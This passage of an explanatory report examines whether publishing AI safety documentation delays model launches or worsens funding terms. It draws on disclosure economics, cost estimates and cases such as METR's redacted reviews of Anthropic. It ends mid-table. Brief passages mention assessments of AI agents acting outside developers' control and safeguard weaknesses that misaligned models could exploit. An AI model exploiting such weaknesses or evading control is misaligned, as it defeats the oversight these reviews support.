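# Does publishing safety documentation slow AI releases or reduce the capital a developer can raise?

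## What developers publish and how its cost could be measured

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The safety documentation they publish describes what a model can do, which dangerous abilities the company tested it for, what the tests found and which safeguards the company added. Companies differ a good deal in how much they publish, and they plausibly have commercial reasons for holding back. Completing a long report could delay the release of a finished product, and the report's contents could help competitors or unsettle investors.

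No published study found so far isolates the effect of publishing safety documentation on frontier developers' launch dates or funding terms. Any answer has to draw on partial evidence from launch dates, funding rounds, cost estimates, and other industries that have had disclosure rules for longer.

### The documents

The oldest of these documents is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a trained model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the data behind it and its measured performance, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. They were concerned about systems that work worse for some people than for others, and their examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment classifier. The template has a heading for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated place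 for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they expected openness to bring some commercial reward because buyers could compare and choose between documented models.

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, whatever title the developer gives it. In the older usage, which NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) sets out for the US Commerce Department, a model card described a single model and a system card described a whole product, often built from several models. Frontier developers no longer clearly distinguish the two. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) counts 124 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, which covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, autonomy and tests by outside organisations.

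Developers also publish two kinds of document that cover more than a single launch. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from a developer's models, such as Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR existing internal materials and answered its questions about that report.

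Samadi's June 2026 review covers four of the large developers. The table shows the review's findings alongside the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Developer | Published with a launch | Safety framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System card | Preparedness Framework | Signed |
| Anthropic | System card | Responsible Scaling Policy | Signed |
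| Google DeepMind | Short model card, with a separate framework report and methodology supplement for Gemini 3 Pro | Frontier Safety Framework | Signed (as Google) |
| Meta | Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Not on the list |

xAI, which Samadi does not cover, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a voluntary document that OpenAI designed to fit the new state laws.

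Those laws have begun to require documentation that developers had been publishing voluntarily. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and, by the launch of each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which it may include in a system card. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same framework and launch report, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, but to publish a summary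 only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Complaints about the cost of "transparency" can refer to publication itself or to the very different kinds of work that come before it. A developer tests a model to find out what it can do and how it misbehaves, adds safeguards such as extra training or filters that block certain requests, and writes up what it found and did. It then publishes some version of that write-up. Each of these steps takes time and money.

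The EU Code separates testing and reporting to the regulator from publication. Signatories evaluate a model before they put it on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again. They then describe the results in a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office without redactions unless national security law requires them. The commitment to publish has its own condition and lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore carry out the tests and write the full report while the public sees a summary, or in some cases nothing. California's law has a similar division. Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

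A developer can also undergo serious outside scrutiny without publishing much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material at AI companies, as financial auditors and security testers already do elsewhere. The auditors would give their full findings to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and the public would get a shortened version. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone could ever justify trust in these companies, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, but confidential audits could still be useful to someone who disagrees with them about that.

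Meta's Muse Spark shows why time spent on safeguards should be measured separately from time spent on publication. According to Samadi, Meta reported that the model probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards brought the remaining risk down to a level Meta considered acceptable. Building and checking those layers takes the same time whether or not Meta publishes the report, so that time shouldn't be counted as a delay caused by publication.

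Developers also decide how much to publish. Samadi finds that even the fuller documents leave out much of the evidence behind a decision to release, so no developer in the review is fully open. Charnock and colleagues suggest several intermediate arrangements for sensitive facts about models used internally, including high-level summaries for the public, details for regulators, and a short delay before wider release. A cost that is trivial for a two-page summary could be significant for a detailed account of how the company allocates its computing power.

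### The exact question

Separating publication from these other activities makes its cost measurable in principle. Suppose a developer ran the same tests and added the same safeguards but kept the results private. The cost of publication is how much sooner the developer would release, in days, or how much better its fundraising terms would be, in dollars. That cost could be zero, or even negative if customers or investors reward developers for publishing their results.

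Holding the tests and safeguards fixed leaves out any extra testing that publication prompts. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure encourages developers to adopt better practices, partly because companies want to look at least as responsible as their rivals. If they are right, a developer that expects outside readers may run tests it would otherwise have skipped. Publishing would then have caused the extra weeks, but under the narrow definition they count as time spent on testing. The narrow figure is useful to a developer deciding whether to post a finished report. A legislator considering a disclosure rule would also want to know about the extra testing and any safety it adds.

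California's law also limits what large developers can keep private. A large developer that launches a new frontier model there can no longer withhold the required summaries, though it may redact trade secrets if it explains the redactions. It can still choose whether to publish more than the law requires, such as a full system card rather than only the summaries.

### Measuring speed

The most direct measure of speed is the number of days between when the developer stops changing the model and when customers can use it. Publication lengthens this interval only if the public document is the last thing to be ready. In an invented example, a developer finishes a model on day 0, completes its tests on day 20 and has its safeguards working on day 30. Staff begin the report on day 10 and finish a private version on day 28, so the model could ship on day 30. The public version needs five more days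 of redaction and legal review, which makes it ready on day 33. If the company insists on publishing at launch, publication delays the release by three days, although staff worked on the report for more than three weeks.

To make launches easier, the EU Code lets a signatory acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it hands over an interim version without delay. The drafters evidently thought that writing the report could hold up a release, which supports the idea that documentation can cause delay. But the report goes to a regulator, so the provision is little evidence about the effect of publishing.

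This measure is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know when a model was finished. Even inside a company, there is no single day 0 if the developer tests the model while still adjusting it. Samadi notes that OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1 and warned that the production version might perform differently, because final parameters and system instructions could still change.

Days between releases are much easier to count because launch dates are public. This second measure can also capture delays that the first one misses. If engineers spend three weeks on a system card for a model that ships on time, the next model may be late instead. But the gap between launches also depends on many other things, including chip supply, the length of training runs and how often the company chooses to release small updates. A developer that sells each minor revision under a new name will appear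 to release models quickly. Comparing gaps between companies therefore gives weak evidence, and it is somewhat better to compare one company's gaps before and after it changed what it published.

### Measuring the price of capital

For capital, the obvious figure is the amount a developer raises, and on its own it can mislead badly. Investors who buy new shares are paying for a fraction of the company. That fraction is the sum invested divided by the post-money valuation, which is the value put on the company in the funding round with the new money included:

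share sold = amount raised ÷ post-money valuation

A developer that raises $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion sells 10% of itself. If investors accept a post-money valuation of only $90 billion, it must sell 11.1% to raise the same amount. If the company is actually worth $100 billion, its existing owners give up an extra stake worth about $1.1 billion. A table of amounts raised would not show this loss, because the developer raises $10 billion in both cases.

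The cost of capital is the return investors demand for their money. In the same example, suppose investors expect the company to be worth $120 billion in a year, with no new shares issued in the meantime. A 10% stake would then be worth $12 billion, a 20% return on the $10 billion they put in. An 11.1% stake would be worth about $13.3 billion, a 33% return. Investors who expect that same future value but insist on the lower valuation are therefore demanding a higher return. Other investors might insist on the lower valuation because they expect the company to be worth less, perhaps after reading something alarming in a system card. The developer gives up the larger stake in either case, and the valuation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

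The amount raised is still somewhat useful, because a round will be smaller if investors refuse to supply part of what a developer wants at any acceptable price. Valuations can also mislead, since an investor may agree to a higher one in exchange for other protections, such as a first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold, and those terms often stay private. For loans, the equivalent price is the interest rate plus any collateral the lender requires.

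### What a direct test would require

Simple comparisons between companies are also confounded by wealth, which affects both how much a developer publishes and how fast it ships or how much it raises. A developer with plenty of staff and cash can produce long system cards, release models often and bargain hard with investors. A poorer developer might publish less, release less often and have less bargaining power. This pattern would not show whether the cards themselves affected release speed or fundraising.

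A clean test would take similar models, publish full documentation for a random selection of them, and compare what followed. The closest study to this involved much smaller stakes. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report adding detailed model cards in November 2022 to 42 popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers measured how weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared that with the change for 92 similar models they left alone. This method is called difference in differences.

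In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 47%), while the untreated models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the untreated group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the two batches went up a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

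The cards described models that were already public, so the experiment could not detect a delayed launch, and it did not measure funding. The 40-minute cards also did not require anyone to decide whether to reveal a dangerous capability. One of the two batches did provide some evidence that documentation can attract users, but a frontier developer would have to weigh any such gain against the time or money it lost by publishing.

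## What economic theory predicts about disclosure, speed and capital

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled why companies reveal private information when no law requires it. They didn't design these models for AI developers, but the models identify ways publishing could help or hurt a developer, and they show how a simple comparison between companies could mislead. The models don't form a single theory. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, describes a varied collection of simplified models, each covering a small part of the problem.

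### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the basic argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a company knows its own quality, can reveal it truthfully at no cost, and wants outsiders to value it highly. Outsiders know this, so when a company keeps quiet, they assume its quality is the average for all companies that keep quiet.

Suppose each company has a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If only companies above 90 reveal their scores, the silent ones average 45. Every company between 45 and 90 would then do better by revealing its score, and once they all do, the silent average drops to 22.5. Companies between 22.5 and 45 then have the same reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

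If the argument held for safety documentation, investors and customers would treat a developer without a system card as if it had the worst possible test results. Almost every developer would therefore publish, and disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. But developers differ widely in how much they reveal, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for them.

### When disclosure has a cost

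Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption of free disclosure in 1983. In his model a company that discloses pays a fixed cost, c. This can be a proprietary cost, meaning the loss a company suffers because competitors learn from what it publishes. A company of quality v is then worth v − c if it discloses. If all companies below some threshold t stay silent, outsiders value a silent company at t/2, the average of scores between 0 and t. The company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way:

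t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With a cost of 10, every company that scores above 20 discloses. A company that scores 60 is worth 50 if it discloses and only 10 if it doesn't, so it pays the cost. A company that scores 15 would be worth only 5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and is worth 10. Once the cost reaches 50, no company discloses, because even a company with a perfect score would be worth no more than the 50 that outsiders assign to a silent one. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general rule that disclosure stops when the cost is at least the gap between the best quality and the average.

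This example shows how funding comparisons can mislead. With a disclosure cost of 10, the companies that disclose are worth an average of 50 after paying it, and the silent ones an average of 10. The disclosing companies are worth more because they were better to begin with, and publishing lowers the value of each by 10. An analyst who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that publishing makes a company five times as valuable. Quality is a confounder here, just as wealth can be in a comparison of real developers.

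Total spending on disclosure can also mislead, because a low total could mean either that publishing is cheap or that it is so expensive that hardly any company does it. At a cost of 10 points, four in five companies disclose, so the average loss across all companies is 8 points. At a cost of 25, half disclose and the average loss is 12.5. At a cost of 45, only one in ten discloses and the average loss falls to 4.5.

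Companies as a group gain nothing from disclosure in this model. Smith points out that disclosure changes which companies get a high price but not the average price, so companies would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Disclosure might still benefit society, because a competitor's gain from reading the document offsets some of the loss to the company that wrote it. If the competitor learns about a better safeguard, other people may benefit too.

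The size of the proprietary cost depends on how competitors react. In Smith's account, a company would announce good news that leads competitors to cut back, such as a technical advance that leaves them further behind, but would prefer to hide good news that encourages them to expand, such as evidence of strong demand. In frontier AI, news of technical progress may not lead competitors to cut back. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

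The cost probably also differs between companies. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) uses a model in which companies with more private information face higher costs of disclosing it. By that reasoning, the leading developer's documents would be the most informative to investors and the most useful to rivals.

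Companies may also stay silent because they have nothing to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling breaks down if some managers lack the information and can't prove that they lack it. If a company with a bad result stays silent, outsiders can't tell it from one that never looked. With the same scores from 0 to 100 and no cost of disclosure, informed companies scoring below about 31 stay silent if outsiders think that one company in five doesn't know its score. The threshold rises to about 41 if outsiders think that half don't know. A developer that publishes no result for a biological weapons test might have found something alarming or might never have run the test. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their internal governance closely, because they might then have to report what they found.

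### How disclosure could make capital cheaper

The discussion so far has assumed that all investors have the same information. In a 1991 paper, Douglas Diamond and Verrecchia considered investors who know different amounts. An investor who might have to sell early worries that buyers will suspect bad news and offer a low price, and so pays less for the shares to begin with. Public information reduces that suspicion, which makes the shares easier to sell. Large investors then want more of them, and the company's cost of capital falls.

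In an invented example, an investor wants a 20% return and expects a stake in a developer to be worth $120 million in a year. The investor would pay $100 million today if they could always sell at a fair price. But there is a one-in-four chance that they will be forced to sell, and suspicious buyers would then pay $12 million less. The expected loss is $3 million, so the investor offers only $97.5 million. This makes the developer's cost of capital about 23%, because it receives $97.5 million for a stake expected to be worth $120 million in a year. If published documents halved the buyers' discount, the investor would offer $98.75 million and the cost of capital would fall to about 21.5%.

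That gain is easily lost if the documents also help competitors. In the example, a leak that reduced the stake's expected value next year by $1.5 million would bring the offer back down to $97.5 million, because the investor would demand a lower return but on a less valuable company. Diamond and Verrecchia also found that disclosure can go too far even without a leak, because it can drive out some of the professional traders who stand ready to buy and sell shares.

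For a privately held AI developer, the benefit is probably small. An investor who puts billions of dollars into a funding round can ask for a confidential briefing, so a public system card may add little, and the shares rarely trade. The mechanism matters more once a company lists on a stock exchange and thousands of investors depend on public information. Anthropic was preparing for a listing in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even for a listed company, a safety document reduces the cost of capital only if it helps investors estimate the company's value.

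### When a costly document works as a signal

A document can also be valuable because it is expensive to produce. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a degree could raise a graduate's wages even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students found it harder to complete. Employers could then treat the degree as evidence of ability.

Suppose investors would pay $5 million more for a developer they believed to be careful. A careful developer has its test records in order, so it can produce a detailed system card for $2 million, while a careless one would have to spend $8 million reconstructing what it did. Only the careful developer publishes, and investors are right to pay more for it. If the careless developer could produce an equally impressive card for $3 million, both would publish and investors could no longer use the card to tell them apart. If the card cost even the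 careful developer $6 million, neither would publish.

In a signaling model, disclosure is evidence of care only if it is more burdensome for careless developers than for careful ones. The length of a system card is therefore a weak signal, especially now that anyone can draft long documents cheaply with AI tools. Letting outside evaluators interview staff and examine internal data is a better one, since a developer with serious problems would expect more harm from it. A developer might also spend millions on a document and recover more than that from investors, so a high production cost isn't evidence of worse funding terms.

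### A simple model of launch delay

These theories are about information and money, and they don't say how long a launch takes. For that, a simple schedule is more useful. Let D be the number of days a developer needs to finish the safety document and L the number of days that the other launch work takes, such as installing safeguards and preparing servers. If both start on the same day and different people do them, the document delays the launch by

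delay = max(0, D − L)

A document that takes 14 days causes no delay if the other work takes 21 days. If the other work takes only 10, the same document delays the launch by four days. Two developers could therefore publish identical documents and have different delays because one is faster at everything else. Extra writers speed up a launch only when the document is the last task to finish. AI tools that speed up the rest of a launch could turn the document into the bottleneck, unless they speed up the writing by as much.

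Writers often have to wait for test results. If writing takes D days and starts s days after the other work begins, and that work takes L days, the launch is delayed by max(0, s + D − L) days. With a 10-day wait, a 14-day document would delay even a 21-day launch by three days. Variation in writing time can also cause delays. Suppose writing starts on time and usually takes 14 days, but one document in five takes 28 because of a dispute over what to reveal. The average is 16.8 days, well under 21, but one launch in five is a week late.

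A developer can avoid delaying a launch by releasing the model first and publishing its documentation later. The delay would then appear in document lag, the number of days from a model's public release to the publication of its system card, instead of in the launch date. The developer can also publish on time by shortening the document. When a launch depends on a document, staff face heavy pressure to finish it even if its quality suffers.

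This is a reasonable argument for separating publication from launch. If a developer had 30 days after release to publish, the delay would be max(0, D − L − 30), which is zero if the document takes no more than 30 days longer than the other work. But the public would use the model without the document for up to 30 days, and the developer could miss the later deadline too. Launch records can show how often documents arrive late.

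### The penalty for candour

The unravelling argument assumes that readers think carefully about what a company has left out. But journalists and rivals often focus on what it has published, because they can quote a reported flaw and have little to quote when there is no report. Suppose a developer loses 5 points of value if it reports a flaw and 2 if it publishes nothing. A developer that knows of a flaw then loses 3 fewer points by publishing nothing. The penalty for silence would rise towards 5 if readers noticed that silent developers were usually the flawed ones. It can stay at 2 if they don't notice this, or if silence has plausible innocent explanations.

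Anthropic's risk reports show how publication attracts criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models was only weak evidence about overall risk. METR could not have reviewed a developer's report in this way if the developer had published nothing comparable. But the criticism may not have hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic published another risk report in August and gave METR extensive access to internal data, which it would have been less likely to do if the February review had caused it serious harm.

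The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, argues that sharing safety information becomes much less useful if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum's members would benefit from protection against those consequences, so its statement is better evidence that developers worry about them than that the losses are large.

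*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a more systematic test by tracing 710 commitments across successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checking whether each developer's own account of the revision identified the change. By a strict standard, the accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and they did not mention 30% at all. Developers were less open about weakened commitments, 70% of which they did not clearly identify, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

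That pattern fits a penalty for candour, although it doesn't prove that developers hid the changes on purpose. Whoever writes a summary may leave out changes they consider minor. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, with no second human coder. Most of the old and new versions are public, so a determined reader can usually find the changes. Anthropic has made this easy since version 2.2 of its framework by publishing a marked-up copy with each revision.

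There is a good case that critics should not be more hostile to a poor system card than to no card at all. If they are, they put the more open company at a disadvantage and give the leading developer a reason to publish less. They can reduce the problem by naming the developers that have stayed silent on the same point and asking them to address it too. For instance, when a company admits to a training error, a reviewer can criticise the error and note which competitors haven't said whether they made the same one.

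The case for leniency is weaker when a card is misleading, because it can do more harm than having no card if people rely on it. Treating every card leniently would also remove the incentive to improve. It would be sensible to put the most pressure on developers that publish no card and less on those that publish poor ones, while still giving a clear advantage to those that publish good ones.

### What developers withhold

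The clearest recent test of these ideas is an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material was important to the findings.

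In the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers.

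This is roughly what the proprietary-cost model predicts. A competitor gains little from knowing that Anthropic is moving faster but could gain a great deal from knowing how. The redactions also don't look like a simple attempt to hide bad news, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion shortly before the company's planned listing. But outsiders can't check whether all the redacted evidence was commercially useful.

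How much companies redact seems to depend on the topic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents acting outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases noted in the report. Publishing safety findings may harm a company less than publishing an account of how it makes faster progress. This reading is tentative because the two reports differed in scope and depth as well as subject.

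Anthropic also gave a safety reason for its redactions. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish called the missing details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Either motive would lead the company to remove the same passages, so the redactions alone can't show how large the proprietary cost was.

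Voluntary commitments let developers withhold information for safety or commercial reasons. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The risk exception is sometimes justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological tests could draw attention to ways of misusing a model. A developer may therefore withhold such results to protect the public, even if publishing them would not help its competitors.

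Proprietary cost is a weaker explanation for what Anthropic left out of the public version of its August risk report. That version said that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Admitting that uncertainty would have told competitors very little about Anthropic's methods. The omission can be read more charitably, because the private version also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

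Charnock and colleagues examine a wider range of information about models that developers use internally. For each type of information a developer would have to disclose, the table lists the risks they identify.

| Information disclosed | What it could reveal | Possible harm to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and computing power | Research strategy or an unreleased model | Competitors copy the strategy or speed up |
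| How staff use the models | Valuable workflows or weak human oversight | Competitors learn, or regulators object |
| Safeguards | Weaknesses that attackers or misaligned models could exploit | Worse security and a damaged reputation |
| Internal governance | Missing controls or poor protection for whistleblowers | A damaged reputation |

Only part of this is proprietary cost. A competitor gains little from learning that a company has poor whistleblower protection, but the company may still want to hide it. Charnock and colleagues think their proposed mix of public summaries and confidential reports would deal with most of the risks. They recommend starting with useful information that companies can reveal with fairly little downside, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. These are reasoned judgements about risk, and the researchers did not measure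 any company's losses.

### Where the assumptions fail

The disclosure models generally assume that companies disclose truthfully. Smith notes that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might ensure this. AI safety claims are much harder to verify, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if outsiders have no access to its internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to do so, because published statements create a record that regulators can use later. This gives some protection against outright lies but less against favourable wording.

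Safety documents also report some findings and omit others, whereas a company in the models reveals or withholds a single fact. A developer might publish twenty reassuring results and omit two bad ones, and readers can treat the omission as bad news only if they know which tests the developer ran. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An evaluator can help by disclosing that material is missing. After METR's notice, readers knew that Anthropic had the relevant evidence and had chosen not to publish it, so they could rule out the innocent explanation in Dye's model.

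Even complete documents can be hard to compare, because developers use different tests and test their models at different stages of training. If readers can't tell whether a result is better than a rival's, a careful developer gains less by publishing it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that a company loses more by withholding information when the information is more precise, which lowers its threshold for disclosure. Standard tests could therefore encourage publication even if proprietary costs stayed the same.

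Companies also disclose bad news more often than the economic models predict, according to research on business forecasts that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear being sued for staying silent. Both motives could apply to AI developers, some of which have published unflattering findings about their own models.

Finally, the economic models rank all information from bad to good, but readers of a safety document may disagree about the order. A report that an AI model can break into well-defended computer networks would worry a regulator, but an investor who expects the developer to sell security services might pay more because of it.

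## What the documents cost in money, staff and days

Published estimates of what it takes to comply with AI disclosure rules range from a few hundred staff hours a year to about €1.4 million per model. Testing accounts for most of the larger sums, and no estimate gives a separate figure for making a finished report public. These figures are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue, so the expense of producing documents is unlikely to stop a large company from publishing, though a delayed launch could cost it far more.

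### Official and independent estimates

The most detailed estimate is from The Future Society, a think tank that wanted binding EU rules for general-purpose AI. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest proposal then under negotiation, a draft article from the European Parliament, and argued that this cost would be negligible. The estimate depends on a model's size, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

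| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside testing | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal testing figure assumes a developer hires five extra people at San Francisco salaries, for three months for the smaller model and a little over five for the larger. Documentation accounts for only about €20,000 to €30,000 of the third item, so writing makes up less than 4% of either total. The rest of that item pays for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check that it follows the rules. The documentation figure comes from a 2021 European Commission study of a different class of AI system. It also doesn't cover publication, because the documents required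 by the draft article were for business customers and regulators.

The percentages are less reliable than the sums. For the larger model, the think tank assumed an investment of about €2 billion, most of it to buy chips and other hardware, because it believed that leading developers could not rent enough. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's law, cites an expert estimate that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. The same compliance bill is roughly 2% of the cost of the training run alone, nearly 30 times the published share. A developer could still easily afford that, but the choice of comparison clearly helped the think tank's case.

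The nearest official US figure comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Developers would have sent the department confidential reports on their training plans, security and safety test results. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that at most 15 companies qualified. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company; it would be 1,000 hours each if only five qualified. The estimate covers reporting to the government but not testing or publication.

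Trade associations told the department that its figure was too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute and is sceptical of AI regulation, also reports an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 per company from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm. Over the 333 hours, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so the estimate must be based on much more work or very expensive lawyers. A 2018 review by the government's auditors found one official paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

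Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read New York's RAISE Act bill and estimate the hours of compliance work. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. One AI-generated breakdown, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, has totals close to the top of those ranges and allots about a fifth of the first-year hours to developing the safety protocol. These estimates are weak because nobody checked them against a real company's records. They also cover a version of the bill that required regular outside audits. New York adopted the act's final text in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law.

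Even if the highest estimate of 2,810 hours is right, the cost is small for a large developer. At $500 an hour, it would be $1.4 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.4 million every 11 minutes.

California's SB 53 has no comparable estimate. The Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but not costs to developers. A system card with the required information satisfies the duty to report at launch, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the added cost is probably low for a company that already publishes system cards. The basic report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Staff could gather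 items like these in an afternoon. The risk summaries required of large developers take longer, unless the company has already written them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did. Such laws therefore mostly burden developers that had been publishing little.

### The price of testing

Outside testing rarely has a public price. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. But some components of the testing have known prices.

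A thorough cybersecurity test may require unpublished software flaws, so that a model can't look up the answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, and EquiStamp said it would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for such flaws. Twenty flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, which could exceed the think tank's entire compliance budget for a large model. The developer could reuse the test on later models, but the flaws would lose their value once they became public.

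Staff are also expensive. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't sell audits, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of people with similar skills. At that rate, ten evaluators working for four weeks would cost about $360,000, excluding computing power.

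Some tests also need outside specialists. The biology tests for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, included two scenarios with 16 participants each and a 16-hour limit, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That is up to 512 hours of expert time, which would cost $128,000 at an assumed rate of $250 an hour. Anthropic also had to recruit the participants and have their work graded.

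A developer pays for testing whether or not it publishes the results. An opponent of disclosure who includes testing in the cost of transparency can reach several million dollars per model, perhaps 100 times the cost of the writing alone.

Time seems to be scarcer than money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so hiring more testers wouldn't help much. Developers who cared mainly about the cost of testing would have little reason to shorten the testers' access. The shorter windows suggest that developers highly value each day before launch, although concern about leaks could also play a part.

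### The length of system cards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the documents that seven developers had published by mid-2025. The table gives its page counts for the five American developers.

| Model | Total pages | Pages on tests for severe risks | Pages on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
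| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
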